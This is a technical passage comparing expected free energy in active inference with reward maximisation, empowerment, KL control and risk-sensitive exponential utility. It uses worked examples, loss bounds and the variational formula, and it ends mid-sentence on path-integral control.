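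The difference matters even more if the rewards are unequal. Let X have reward 1 and Y reward 0, with β = 1, reliable doors and no other states, so that C is (0.731, 0.269). An agent that scores actions one at a time and averages the scores goes to X every time. An agent that compares the overall distribution with C goes to Y on 27% of occasions, because this brings the divergence down to zero, even though Y is worse and X is always available. Da Costa and colleagues describe active-inference agents as keeping themselves distributed according to C, which fits the second agent better.

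Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest expected free energy is deterministic. In their simulation, an agent moves through four rooms, each with food in one corner, and dies if it runs out of energy. Their own agent maximises the entropy of its actions, and over a long run it visits all four rooms. The agent that minimises expected free energy stays in a small part of the arena. Its moves always succeed, so the environment adds no entropy, and its objective does not reward varying its actions.

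### Does the bonus keep options open?

Barp and colleagues describe the entropy bonus as a way for the agent to keep its options open. Kuhn uses the same phrase. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) also use it in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, reasoning that an agent with high entropy over future events commits itself least to any particular course. Da Costa and colleagues credit the idea to a 2008 paper by Klyubin and colleagues.

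That paper, though, is about a different quantity called empowerment. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, defines empowerment as the largest mutual information that an agent can create between its actions and what it later observes. Under full observation this is

$$\max_{\pi}\left(H[\bar Q(s)]-\sum_a\pi(a)H[Q(s|a)]\right).$$

The second term is the average entropy of the outcome given the agent's action. Empowerment subtracts this entropy, while minimising G favours actions for which it is high, so the two objectives can favour opposite behaviour.

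Suppose a building has eight equally good floors and three lifts. In the working lift, each of the eight buttons leads to its own floor. In the faulty lift, a button works half the time and otherwise sends the lift to a floor drawn at random from all eight. In the broken lift, every button leads to a random floor.

| Lift | Entropy of the floor, given the button | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | 2.08 |
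| Faulty | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| Broken | 2.08 | 0 |

Someone who wanted to keep their options open would take the working lift, because all three lifts can reach every floor but only the working one lets the passenger choose. An agent that minimises G takes the broken lift, and would give up as much as 2.08/β of reward to do so. Comparing the overall distribution with C doesn't make the agent favour keeping its options open either. If it presses buttons at random, the floor has an entropy of 2.08 nats in every lift, so the agent has no preference among them.

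Friston and colleagues are right about commitment in one sense, since nobody, including the passenger, can predict where the broken lift will stop. More choices can still help an agent that minimises G, because one of them may have a better score, but that is true of any agent that maximises something.

Kiefer argues that empowerment and expected free energy are closely related. If we leave out the preferences, minimising G maximises the mutual information between states and observations. Since actions determine how the states change, Kiefer infers that the agent in effect maximises the mutual information between its actions and its observations. The broken lift is a counterexample, because seeing the floor number when the doors open gives the passenger 2.08 nats of information about where the lift is, while pressing the button gave none.

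Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did find that the two objectives produce similar behaviour. Their agents lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and had to stand on a source to tell whether it held food. Both the active-inference agent and the empowerment agent mostly stayed around a single source. But on this grid a living agent's moves always have their intended result, and only the food is random, so the experiment doesn't test a case like the broken lift.

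In a simulation, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues changed one of their four rooms so that every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. They also gave their own agent an extra reward for the entropy of the next state given the action, the same entropy that appears in G. As they increased the weight of this reward, the agent spent more time in the random room, where its actions made no difference. Empowerment agents in the original rooms preferred the middle of a room, from which they could reach many different squares. The random room was less attractive when the agents gave more weight to the future, because they could not rely on reaching food without control over their movements.

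## When the entropy term can be dropped

Under full observation, an agent that minimises G maximises expected reward plus the bonus H/β. It therefore prefers action a to action b exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|a)}[R(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|b)}[R(s)]>\frac{1}{\beta}\left(H[Q(s|b)]-H[Q(s|a)]\right).$$

The agent's choice depends only on differences between the actions. The bonus therefore doesn't change the choice if every action earns the same bonus, however large, or if the actions differ more in reward than in bonus. We can use this to work out when the agent chooses as a reward maximiser would, assuming throughout that it sees its state and knows the transition probabilities.

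### Deterministic transitions

If each action always leads to one known state, every action has a predictive entropy of zero. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero, and the agent ranks actions by reward whatever the value of β. The same holds for plans of any length, because a fixed plan from a known state produces only one path. An agent that solves a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, would rank its plans in the same order with or without the entropy term.

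The entropy term can still change the agent's choice when the environment is almost deterministic. Suppose that one action always works and another has a 1% chance of slipping into a state whose reward is lower by L. The possible slip lowers the second action's expected reward by 0.01L but gives it an entropy of 0.056 nats. With β = 1, the agent prefers the second action as long as L is below 5.6. If the chance of a slip is one in a million, this limit rises to 14.8. For any finite β and any finite loss, the agent prefers the risky action if the loss is possible but unlikely enough. It gives up little expected reward in such cases, but it still doesn't choose as a reward maximiser would.

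### Equal entropy for every action

If every action has the same entropy, the right-hand side of the inequality is again zero. The entropy of the agent's path is then the same for every policy with a given number of steps, so it cannot affect the choice between them. In the corridor with four squares, for example, every move has an entropy of 0.325 nats, even a move into a wall.

Over several steps, the entropy term can be dropped only if the entropy is the same for all actions in all states the agent might reach. Suppose every move in a quiet room succeeds, while every move in a noisy room ends on a random square. Moves within each room have equal entropy, but an agent choosing between the rooms would get a larger entropy bonus in the noisy one.

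Equal entropies arise naturally when an action shifts the outcome without changing the noise. If the next position is s + a plus a random error w, whose distribution p does not depend on the action, then

$$H[Q(s'|a)]=-\sum_{s'}p(s'-s-a)\ln p(s'-s-a)=-\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w).$$

The action has disappeared from the last expression, because shifting a distribution only relabels its outcomes.

Walls can spoil this. On a ten-by-ten grid, suppose that a move works with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Nearly every move has three possible results and an entropy of 0.639 nats. But if an agent in a corner moves into one wall, the other wall blocks one of the slips, so the agent stays put with probability 0.9. That move has an entropy of 0.325 nats, which gives the agent a small reason to leave corners.

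In control engineering, the standard model with shifted noise is the linear-Gaussian system

$$x'=Ax+Bu+w,$$

where x is the state, u is the control that the agent chooses, A and B are fixed matrices, and w is Gaussian noise with covariance W. The next state has entropy ½ ln det(2πeW), which does not depend on u. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, explains why: the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its covariance, and a control that is simply added to the state moves only the mean.

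Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, prove that the exploratory terms of expected free energy are constant in linear-Gaussian systems, which leaves KL control. KL control still contains the entropy of the predicted state, but with an added control that is constant as well. If the preferences are Gaussian, with mean m and covariance V, the agent then simply minimises the expected value of

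$$\tfrac12(x'-m)^\top V^{-1}(x'-m),$$

a quadratic cost of the kind that control engineers have long used. Both papers are about systems that the agent observes through noise, but the argument about entropy works just as well when it sees the state.

The condition fails if the agent's action affects the size of the noise. For example, running across ice makes a person's final position harder to predict than walking does. If running doubles the standard deviation of that position in one dimension, it raises the entropy by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The extra spread affects a reward maximiser's choice only if it changes the expected reward, but an agent that minimises G also gets a bonus of 0.693/β for running.

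### Preferences strong enough to outweigh the entropy

The entropy of a distribution over n states lies between 0 and ln n, so the right-hand side of the inequality is at most (ln n)/β. If one action's expected reward is at least δ higher than every other action's, the agent takes that action whenever β is greater than (ln n)/δ.

This guarantee is often stronger than necessary. In the earlier choice between a certain reward of 1 and a fair coin flip between two states with reward 0.5 each, the gap δ is 0.5 and there are three states, so the guarantee requires β above 2.20. But the flip reaches only two of the states, so its entropy is 0.693, and the agent switches to the certain reward at β = 0.693/0.5 = 1.39.

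The required β rises quickly as the gap narrows. With 100 states and a gap of 0.001, it is 4,605. If two actions have the same expected reward, the entropy term determines the choice between them at any finite β, but the agent loses no reward as a result.

### How much reward the bonus can cost

If the agent chooses a worse action because of the bonus, how much reward can it lose? We derive a bound here rather than take one from a published paper. Let a* be the action with the highest expected reward, and let â be the action the agent chooses. Write R(a) and H(a) for the expected reward and the predictive entropy of action a. Since the agent chose â,

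$$R(\hat a)+\frac{H(\hat a)}{\beta}\geq R(a^*)+\frac{H(a^*)}{\beta}.$$

Rearranging gives the loss in one step:

$$R(a^*)-R(\hat a)\leq\frac{H(\hat a)-H(a^*)}{\beta}\leq\frac{\ln n}{\beta}.$$

The argument extends to an infinite horizon if we discount the entropy of each transition at the same rate as the reward, which is one of several ways to put discounting into expected free energy. For a closed-loop policy π, let J(π) be the expected discounted reward and K(π) the expected discounted entropy. Each step adds at most ln n to the entropy before discounting, and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so K(π) lies between 0 and (ln n)/(1 − γ). If π* maximises J and π̂ maximises J + K/β, the same rearrangement gives

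$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\leq\frac{K(\hat\pi)-K(\pi^*)}{\beta}\leq\frac{\ln n}{\beta(1-\gamma)}.$$

With 100 states, β = 10 and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.46 per step and 46 in total. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the bonus could reduce the agent's return by nearly half of that maximum.

A loss that large can happen. Suppose one of the 100 states is a home with a reward of 1, and the other 99 each have a reward of 0.54. In every state the agent can either go home for certain or move to a state drawn at random from all 100. The random action has an expected reward of 0.545 and an entropy bonus of 0.461, for a total of 1.005. Going home has a total of 1, so the agent always chooses the random action. Its return is about 54, when it could have had 100 by staying at home. This happens partly because the preference distribution C gives home a probability of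 only 0.50. Home is far more attractive than any other single state, but there are 99 others.

β must be at least 461 to guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the highest possible return in a problem with 100 states. A state of reward 0 is then about 10⁻²⁰⁰ times as probable under C as a state of reward 1. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent so small a ratio, so a program using that format would have to work with logarithms.

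We can often tighten the bound by looking at the transitions. If no action can lead to more than k states, ln k can replace ln n. If all the entropies lie between a minimum and a maximum, the difference between the two can replace ln n instead. On the slippery ten-by-ten grid, the entropies lie between 0.325 and 0.639 nats, so with β = 10 and γ = 0.99 the bound falls from 46 to 3.1. In the corridor, the difference is zero, so the bound is too. If the number of states is unlimited, an entropy can be arbitrarily large, and only a limit on the differences can give a bound.

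Wei proves a more general bound, which covers an agent that optimises the wrong reward and also has the wrong transition probabilities. The loss from the wrong reward also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). The loss from the wrong transition probabilities grows with the square of that factor, so over a long horizon a poor model could cause a much larger loss than an entropy bonus.

### The limit of very strong preferences

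In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa and colleagues examine what happens as β grows without limit. They assume finitely many states and actions, a fixed last step, and an agent that knows the transition probabilities. The reward depends only on the state, but the state can include the previous state and action, so the reward can depend on those too.

They first show that, in the limit, any plan that minimises G also maximises expected reward. β multiplies the reward but not the entropy, so among a finite number of plans any difference in expected reward eventually outweighs the entropy. If several plans tie for the highest expected reward, the agent takes the one with the most entropy.

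In the limit, the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. Da Costa and colleagues also describe this as choosing the plan that puts the most probability on the states with the highest reward, but those plans can differ. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1. One plan gives an even chance of 0 or 1, and another always gives 0.9. The first puts more probability on the best state, but the second has the higher expected reward, and the agent chooses it whenever β is above 1.73.

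The difference depends on when we take the limit. If we first let β go to infinity, C puts all its probability on the best state. Both plans then have an infinite G, because each gives some probability to a state that has zero probability under C, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. In their proof, Da Costa and colleagues instead find the agent's choice at each finite β and then let β grow.

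In the standard scheme for choosing an action, the agent gives each plan a weight of exp(−G), adds up the weights of all plans that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the largest total. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit, an agent that plans one step ahead with this scheme is Bellman optimal, meaning that no closed-loop policy earns a higher expected reward from any state. They say the scheme falls short of this over longer horizons because it includes later actions that the agent would not take.

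Adding up the weights can lead an agent to the worse action when β is finite. Suppose every move succeeds, and action A leads to a place with ten exits, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the rest nothing. Action B leads to a place with ten exits that each give 0.9. With β = 10, the exponentials of βR add up to about 22,000 for A and 81,000 for B, so the agent picks B. It switches to A only when β exceeds about 23. The agent would pick A at any β if it chose the single plan with the lowest G. Removing the entropy term from G would not help, because no plan in this example has any predictive entropy.

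This problem disappears in the limit, because the best plan comes to outweigh all the lower-scoring ones combined. If the transitions are deterministic, the standard scheme is therefore optimal in the limit over any finite horizon. Da Costa and colleagues say that it is optimal for one step but not beyond, which must mean that there is no general guarantee for longer horizons. With random transitions, the scheme can fail however large β is, because it scores fixed plans.

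### A fork that the agent will be able to see

Suppose a traveller can go forward or stop at an inn. Going forward leads to one of two forks with equal probability, and the traveller sees which one on arrival. At each fork, the matching turn earns 1 and the other earns 0. Stopping at the inn earns 0.8 on the second step, whatever the traveller does next.

| Plan or policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
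| Forward, then left | 0.5 |
| Forward, then right | 0.5 |
| Stop at the inn, then either turn | 0.8 |
| Forward, then the turn that matches the fork | 1 |

The last row is a closed-loop policy, so it does not appear in the list of fixed plans. An open-loop planner therefore stops at the inn, even if it chooses again after every step. It would turn the right way at a fork, but it never reaches one because it scores stopping at the inn higher than any fixed plan that leads there.

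Stronger preferences don't help either. The fork is random, so the forward plans have a path entropy of 0.693 nats and score 0.5 + 0.693/β. With β below 2.31, this score is more than 0.8, so the traveller goes forward, sees the fork, chooses again and earns 1. With β above 2.31, the traveller stops at the inn and earns 0.8. The entropy bonus happened to make up for the poor planning, so removing it makes this traveller worse off.

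The entropy bonus can reduce expected reward by at most (ln n)/β per step, but the loss from planning open-loop has no such limit. If going forward leads to one of ten equally likely forks, and each fork rewards a different one of ten turns, every fixed plan that goes forward has an expected reward of 0.1, while the closed-loop policy still earns 1. For any β above about 230, the open-loop planner would take a sure 0.11 instead of going forward, even though the closed-loop policy is certain to earn 1 there.

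In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston and colleagues acknowledge that most applications of active inference score fixed sequences of actions, and object that an agent can evaluate only a relatively small number of them. Limited computing power isn't the only problem, since the traveller at the fork could list every plan and still stop at the inn.

Their remedy is to define expected free energy recursively. At the last step, G is the divergence of the next state from the preferences. At earlier steps it is

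$$G(a|s)=D_{KL}\left(Q(s'|s,a)\,\|\,C(s')\right)+\mathbb{E}_{Q(s'|s,a)}\left[\min_{a'}G(a'|s')\right].$$

The minimum is inside the average, so the agent can plan a different action for each state it might reach. The traveller works out the correct turn at each fork and scores going forward at 1 + 0.693/β, which is better than the inn's score at every β.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large β, this recursive scheme coincides with backward induction and is Bellman optimal over any finite horizon. Among actions with equal expected future reward, it again selects the one that leads to the most entropy. At finite β, the recursion is a Bellman equation in which each transition contributes its expected reward plus H/β. The argument for the loss bound therefore applies here too, so the agent loses at most T(ln n)/β over T undiscounted steps.

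### The entropy of a path and the entropy of each step

Fixed plans raise one more problem, because the path entropy and the approximation that adds up the entropies of each step can rank them differently. The approximation treats the states at different times as if they were independent. For a fixed plan from a known state, the difference is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}H[Q(s_t)]-H[Q(s_1,\ldots,s_T)]=\sum_{t=2}^{T}I(s_{t-1};s_t),$$

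where I(s_{t−1}; s_t) is the mutual information between one state and the next. Mutual information is never negative, so the sum is never smaller than the path entropy. The two are equal only if each state tells us nothing about the next.

The sum therefore gives an agent extra credit for random events with lasting effects, which is why it counted the earlier coin toss between two rooms ten times. With β = 10, an agent that uses the path entropy would give up at most 0.069 of its total reward to choose its room by coin toss, while one that uses the sum of the step entropies would give up as much as 0.69. The sum is also the same whether the coin is tossed once or again at every step, although tossing it at every step gives a path entropy of 6.93 nats.

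This affects when we can drop the entropy term. If the transitions are deterministic, both counts are zero. But noise that has the same entropy for every action makes only the path entropy constant. In the corridor, for an agent that starts on the goal:

| Plan | Path entropy | Sum of step entropies |
|---|---|---|
| EAST, then WEST | 0.650 | 0.921 |
| EAST, then EAST | 0.650 | 0.850 |

The plans differ because going back west leaves the agent's final position more spread out than pushing on against the eastern wall.

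The same thing happens in a linear-Gaussian system if the agent can choose the matrix A, which Corva calls multiplicative control. Suppose a position starts at a known value and receives noise of variance 1 at each of two steps. Between the steps, the agent can either leave the position alone or double it. The final variance is 2 without doubling and 5 with it, so the sum of step entropies favours doubling by ½ ln(5/2) = 0.458 nats. The path entropy is the same either way, because each transition adds the same noise.

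If preferences are strong enough, we can drop the entropy term whichever way we count entropy, because neither count can exceed T ln n over T steps. Da Costa and colleagues' result about plans in the limit of strong preferences therefore still holds if we sum the entropies of the individual steps, although the agent may break ties between plans differently.

The path entropy looks expensive to compute, since with 100 states and ten steps there are 10²⁰ possible paths. But the agent doesn't need to list them to find the path entropy of a fixed plan. Since the next state depends only on the present state and action,

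$$H[Q(s_1,\ldots,s_T)]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_s Q(s_{t-1}=s)\,H[T(s,a_{t-1},\cdot)].$$

This uses the same state probabilities as the approximation. It also needs the entropy of each transition, but the agent can calculate these entropies once and reuse them for every plan. The preference part of G is the same in both versions because C is a product over the steps. So under full observation there is little reason to use the approximation, but it is common in practice. Wei notes that pymdp, one of the main software packages for active inference, predicts the state at each step separately, as the approximation does.

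## Risk-sensitive expected utility

An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. Many people would take the sure 1, and a few would gamble. Expected utility can describe all three preferences, because utility need not be proportional to reward.

### Exponential utility and its certainty equivalent

Let U be the total undiscounted reward of a history. The exponential utility of that history is exp(θU)/θ, where θ is the agent's risk sensitivity. Dividing by θ makes utility rise with reward whether θ is positive or negative. If θ is negative, each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before, so the agent is risk-averse. If θ is positive, each extra unit adds more, so the agent is risk-seeking.

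Utilities on this scale are hard to interpret, so it helps to turn them back into rewards. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, obtain it by applying the inverse of the utility function to the expected utility, which gives

$$\mathrm{CE}_\theta(U)=\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[\exp(\theta U)\right].$$

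If the reward U is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and θ = −1, the average of exp(−U) is (1 + 0.135)/2 = 0.568, and the certainty equivalent is −ln 0.568 = 0.57. If θ = +1, the average of exp(U) is (1 + 7.389)/2 = 4.195, and the certainty equivalent is ln 4.195 = 1.43. As θ approaches zero, the certainty equivalent approaches the expected reward of 1.

van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2010), in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, prove that this pattern is general. Unless the reward is certain, its certainty equivalent rises steadily with θ, from the worst possible reward at one extreme to the best possible reward at the other. (They work with costs, which reverses the sign of θ. Much of the control literature does the same.)

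Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the certainty equivalent, so the agent's attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much it already has. Doubling every reward has the same effect on choices as doubling θ. The scale of rewards therefore affects the choices of an agent with exponential utility, as it does for an agent that minimises expected free energy with a fixed preference strength β.

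### Mean and variance

For small θ, a series expansion gives

$$\mathrm{CE}_\theta(U)\approx\mathbb{E}[U]+\frac{\theta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[U].$$

A risk-averse agent thus subtracts a penalty for variance, and a risk-seeking agent adds a bonus. The formula is exact for every θ if the total reward is Gaussian. Nass and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simulated investment problem with 30 assets, with mean returns falling from 4 for the first asset to 0.5 for the last, and standard deviations from 2 to 0.01. More risk-averse agents had narrower distributions of returns and lower averages. If an investor had to choose only the first asset or only the last, the formula would give a value of 4 + 2θ for the first and about 0.5 for the last, so the investor would choose the last, safer asset once θ fell below about −1.75.

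The approximation can be very inaccurate for other distributions. The even chance of 0 or 2 has a variance of 1. At θ = −0.1 the approximation gives 0.95, which is correct to three decimal places. At θ = −1 it gives 0.5 instead of 0.57. At θ = −5 it gives −1.5 instead of 0.14, although neither outcome of the gamble is below zero.

Suppose someone offers the agent a free lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning 10. The ticket has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, so at θ = −1 the approximation gives it a value of −3.5, and an agent using the approximation would refuse it. Under exponential utility the ticket's value is 0.105, and an agent maximizing exponential utility never prefers to refuse something that cannot make it worse off.

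### Planning ahead

In *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*, Chapman and Smith (2021) trace exponential utility in control to Howard and Matheson, who applied it to finite-state Markov decision processes in 1972. In 1973 Jacobson solved the case of a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. Whittle generalised Jacobson's theory in the 1980s and 1990s, in particular to systems whose state the controller cannot fully observe.

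Exponential utility suits sequential problems because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The agent can therefore separate the reward it has already collected from the reward still to come, and backward induction works almost as before:

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)+\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\exp\left(\theta V_{t+1}(s')\right)\right].$$

This recursion differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in replacing the average over next states with a certainty equivalent. With most other utility functions, an agent also has to keep track of the reward it has accumulated. If utility is the square root of total reward, for example, the agent becomes less cautious as that total grows, so its best action depends on its past rewards as well as its state. Chapman and Smith prove that exponential utility doesn't require tracking past rewards, even when states and actions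 are continuous. The recursion assumes undiscounted rewards, because discounting would change the effective θ from one step to the next.

### The variational formula

Exponential utility is closely related to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Take any reference distribution μ over outcomes and let ν be another distribution over the same outcomes. Then

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[e^{\theta U}\right]=
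\begin{cases}
\displaystyle\max_\nu\left\{\mathbb{E}_\nu[U]-\frac{1}{\theta}D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)\right\}, & \theta>0,\\[2ex]
\displaystyle\min_\nu\left\{\mathbb{E}_\nu[U]+\frac{1}{|\theta|}D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)\right\}, & \theta<0.
\end{cases}$$

Lleo and Runggaldier (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy–Entropy Duality*, credit this relation to Dai Pra and colleagues in 1996. The proof is short if there are finitely many outcomes. Define a tilted distribution by multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(θU) and rescaling:

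$$\nu^*(x)=\frac{\mu(x)\,e^{\theta U(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[e^{\theta U}\right]}.$$

Substituting ν* into the definition of the divergence gives

$$D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\nu^*)=D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)-\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[U]+\ln\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[e^{\theta U}\right].$$

Dividing by θ and rearranging, we get

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[e^{\theta U}\right]=\mathbb{E}_\nu[U]-\frac{1}{\theta}D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)+\frac{1}{\theta}D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\nu^*).$$

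The left-hand side does not involve ν. The last term on the right is zero when ν = ν*. For any other ν it has the same sign as θ, which proves both cases.

In the gamble with even odds of 0 or 2, θ = −1 tilts the probability of winning from 0.5 to 0.119. The expected reward under the tilted odds is 0.238 and the divergence from even odds is 0.328, which add up to the certainty equivalent of 0.566. With θ = +1, the probability of winning rises to 0.881, and the certainty equivalent is the expected reward minus the divergence, 1.762 − 0.328 = 1.434.

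### A cautious agent and its adversary

To apply the formula to a choice, we take the reference to be the predictive distribution Q for the action or policy under consideration. A risk-averse agent then evaluates each option as if an adversary would distort the odds against the agent. The adversary incurs a penalty of 1/|θ| units of reward for each nat of distortion, so a more risk-averse agent imagines an adversary with a smaller penalty per nat.

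Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) formulate this as an explicit game in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*. At each step, the controller proposes a distribution for the next state, the adversary replaces it with another, and the system follows the replacement. The adversary incurs a penalty for the divergence between the two distributions. In Lleo and Runggaldier's investment problem, the adversary shifts the mean of the market's random movements and incurs a penalty proportional to the square of the shift.

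This reading also explains why engineers use exponential utility when they do not trust their models. For a negative θ, the formula guarantees that under any distribution ν

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[U]\geq\mathrm{CE}_\theta(U)-\frac{1}{|\theta|}D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,Q).$$

If the agent values a gamble at 0.57 with θ = −1, and the real odds are 0.1 nats away from the odds it believes in, its expected reward is still at least 0.47. In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP*, Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues (2022) describe this protection as covering every model within a given divergence of the nominal one.

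However, this protection doesn't cover outcomes that have zero probability under the agent's model, because the divergence would be infinite if the adversary made them possible. The adversary can only change the probabilities of the other outcomes. If the model is deterministic, it can change nothing, so a risk-averse agent plans exactly as a risk-neutral one would. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equivalence. Risk aversion therefore doesn't protect an agent whose deterministic model is wrong.

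Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, trained simulated agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart, then tested them with poles of length 0.2 to 0.8. The risk-neutral agent performed much worse when the pole changed, while the risk-sensitive agent coped better. This result is encouraging, but the guarantee may not explain it. In the standard version of the task, the cart and pole move without noise, so a pole of a different length produces movements with zero probability under the original model. The divergence is then infinite and the guarantee is empty.

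### An optimist that chooses its luck

When θ is positive, the agent is risk-seeking and the formula contains a maximum instead of a minimum. The agent evaluates each option as if it could choose favourable odds but lost 1/θ units of reward for each nat of divergence from the real odds. This choice is imagined, so the real odds stay the same.

An example from van den Broek and colleagues shows how this affects behaviour. An agent steers towards a target while Gaussian noise pushes it around. It pays half the square of its steering speed at each moment, and half the square of its remaining distance at the end. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time and one unit of time is left, their solution, with the sign of θ reversed, is to steer at a speed of

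$$\frac{d}{2+\theta},$$

where d is the distance to the target. A risk-neutral agent steers at d/2. With θ = 1 the agent steers at only d/3, leaving more to luck, and with θ = −1 it steers at d. At θ = −2 or below, the expected exponential cost is infinite whatever the agent does, so the objective no longer gives it any reason to prefer one action to another.

As θ becomes very large, the agent stops steering because it counts on the noise to carry it to the target. Van den Broek and colleagues point out that an extremely risk-averse agent also sees no point in steering if the worst possible cost is finite and the noise can always bring it about.

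### Where expected free energy fits

Expected free energy is also in the variational formula, but the predictive distribution takes a different place in it. Consider a single step in a fully observed environment with n states, where the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Let the reference μ be uniform, so that every state has probability 1/n, and set θ = β. The divergence of any ν from the uniform distribution is ln n − H(ν), so the expression inside the maximum becomes

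$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[R]+\frac{1}{\beta}H(\nu)-\frac{\ln n}{\beta}.$$

If we replace ν with the predictive distribution Q(s|a), we get the expected reward plus the entropy bonus, minus a constant. Ranking actions by this expression is the same as ranking them by G.

The tilted distribution ν* has a familiar form too. It is proportional to exp(βR), so it is the preference distribution C. The identity from the proof then becomes

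$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_s e^{\beta R(s)}\right)=\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R]+\frac{1}{\beta}H[Q]-\frac{\ln n}{\beta}\right\}+\frac{1}{\beta}G(a).$$

The left-hand side is the value of the best conceivable distribution over states, which is the same for every action. G(a)/β is how far the value of the distribution that action a produces falls below that maximum. G(a) is zero exactly when Q(s|a) equals C.

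With exponential utility, by contrast, Q is the reference, and the formula then looks for the best or worst alternative to it. The two objectives can rank actions in opposite orders. Take again the three states with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, where C at β = 1 is (0.186, 0.307, 0.506):

| Action's result | Expected reward | Certainty equivalent at θ = 1 | Reward plus entropy at β = 1 | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
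| Reward 1 for certain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| States distributed as in C | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Each state equally likely | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.60 | 0.08 |

An agent with exponential utility chooses the certain 1 at any θ, because no gamble here can yield more. An agent that minimises G ranks the certain 1 last of the three options.

β and θ also have opposite effects as they grow. A larger θ makes an agent with exponential utility more of a gambler, until only the best possible outcome counts. A larger β brings the other agent closer to maximising expected reward. In both cases a nat of divergence costs less reward, but only the agent with exponential utility gets to imagine different odds, so only that agent can exploit the lower price.

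Noorani and colleagues also set the reference to a uniform distribution to connect exponential utility with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. They call the assumption heuristic, yet conclude that the maximum-entropy objective is a special case of theirs. This conclusion is too strong, because the reference in their objective is the distribution of histories that the agent's own policy produces. If that distribution were uniform whatever the policy, every policy would have the same certainty equivalent, and the agent would have no basis for choosing among them. To get the maximum-entropy objective, one has to stop evaluating the policy's distribution and let the agent choose ν instead.

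### Paying to change the odds

Some control problems do let the agent choose ν. In the mid-2000s, Bert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov developed methods for systems that drift randomly when left alone. In Todorov's discrete-time version, the passive dynamics μ(s′|s) give the probability of each next state if the controller does nothing. The controller can pick any distribution ν(s′|s) that gives no probability to transitions that are impossible under μ, but it is penalized for the divergence between ν and μ. Dvijotham and Todorov note that without this penalty, the controller would send the system to the best state every time.

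If a nat of divergence costs 1/θ units of reward, with θ > 0, the Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=R(s)+\max_\nu\left\{\mathbb{E}_\nu[V(s')]-\frac{1}{\theta}D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)\right\}.$$

By the variational formula, the maximum equals a certainty equivalent under the passive dynamics:

$$V(s)=R(s)+\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\sum_{s'}\mu(s'|s)\,e^{\theta V(s')}.$$

Engineers call the operation on the right "log-sum-exp". It behaves like a soft version of the maximum, since large values dominate the sum. If we write z(s) = exp(θV(s)), the equation becomes

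$$z(s)=e^{\theta R(s)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s'|s)\,z(s'),$$

which is linear in z. The controller no longer has to search over actions at every state. It solves a set of linear equations and then makes each next state more likely than it was under the passive dynamics in proportion to its z.

Suppose a system drifts left or right with equal probability, and ending on the right gives a reward of 1. At θ = 1, the best controller raises the probability of going right to 0.731. Subtracting the divergence penalty of 0.111 leaves a value of 0.620. A risk-seeking spectator with θ = 1 who receives the same reward but cannot influence the system also values it at 0.620, as if the odds of going right were better than even.

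If the passive dynamics are uniform and only one step remains, the controller chooses exactly C. Its expected free energy is then zero, and its value reaches the upper limit in the variational formula. Most agents cannot do this, because their actions can produce only a few distributions.

In Kappen's continuous-time version, the agent steers by pushing in the same directions as the noise, and pushing is penalized more heavily in directions where the noise is weak. The value of a state is then an average over the paths that the uncontrolled system might take, so the agent can estimate it by running simulations. In *A path integral approach to agent planning*, Kappen, Wiegerinck and van den Broek describe the value function as a free energy, a term from physics.

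Van den Broek and colleagues extended this method to risk-sensitive agents. Suppose that an ordinary, risk-neutral controller would evaluate the uncontrolled paths with a coefficient of k. A controller with risk sensitivity θ then has the value

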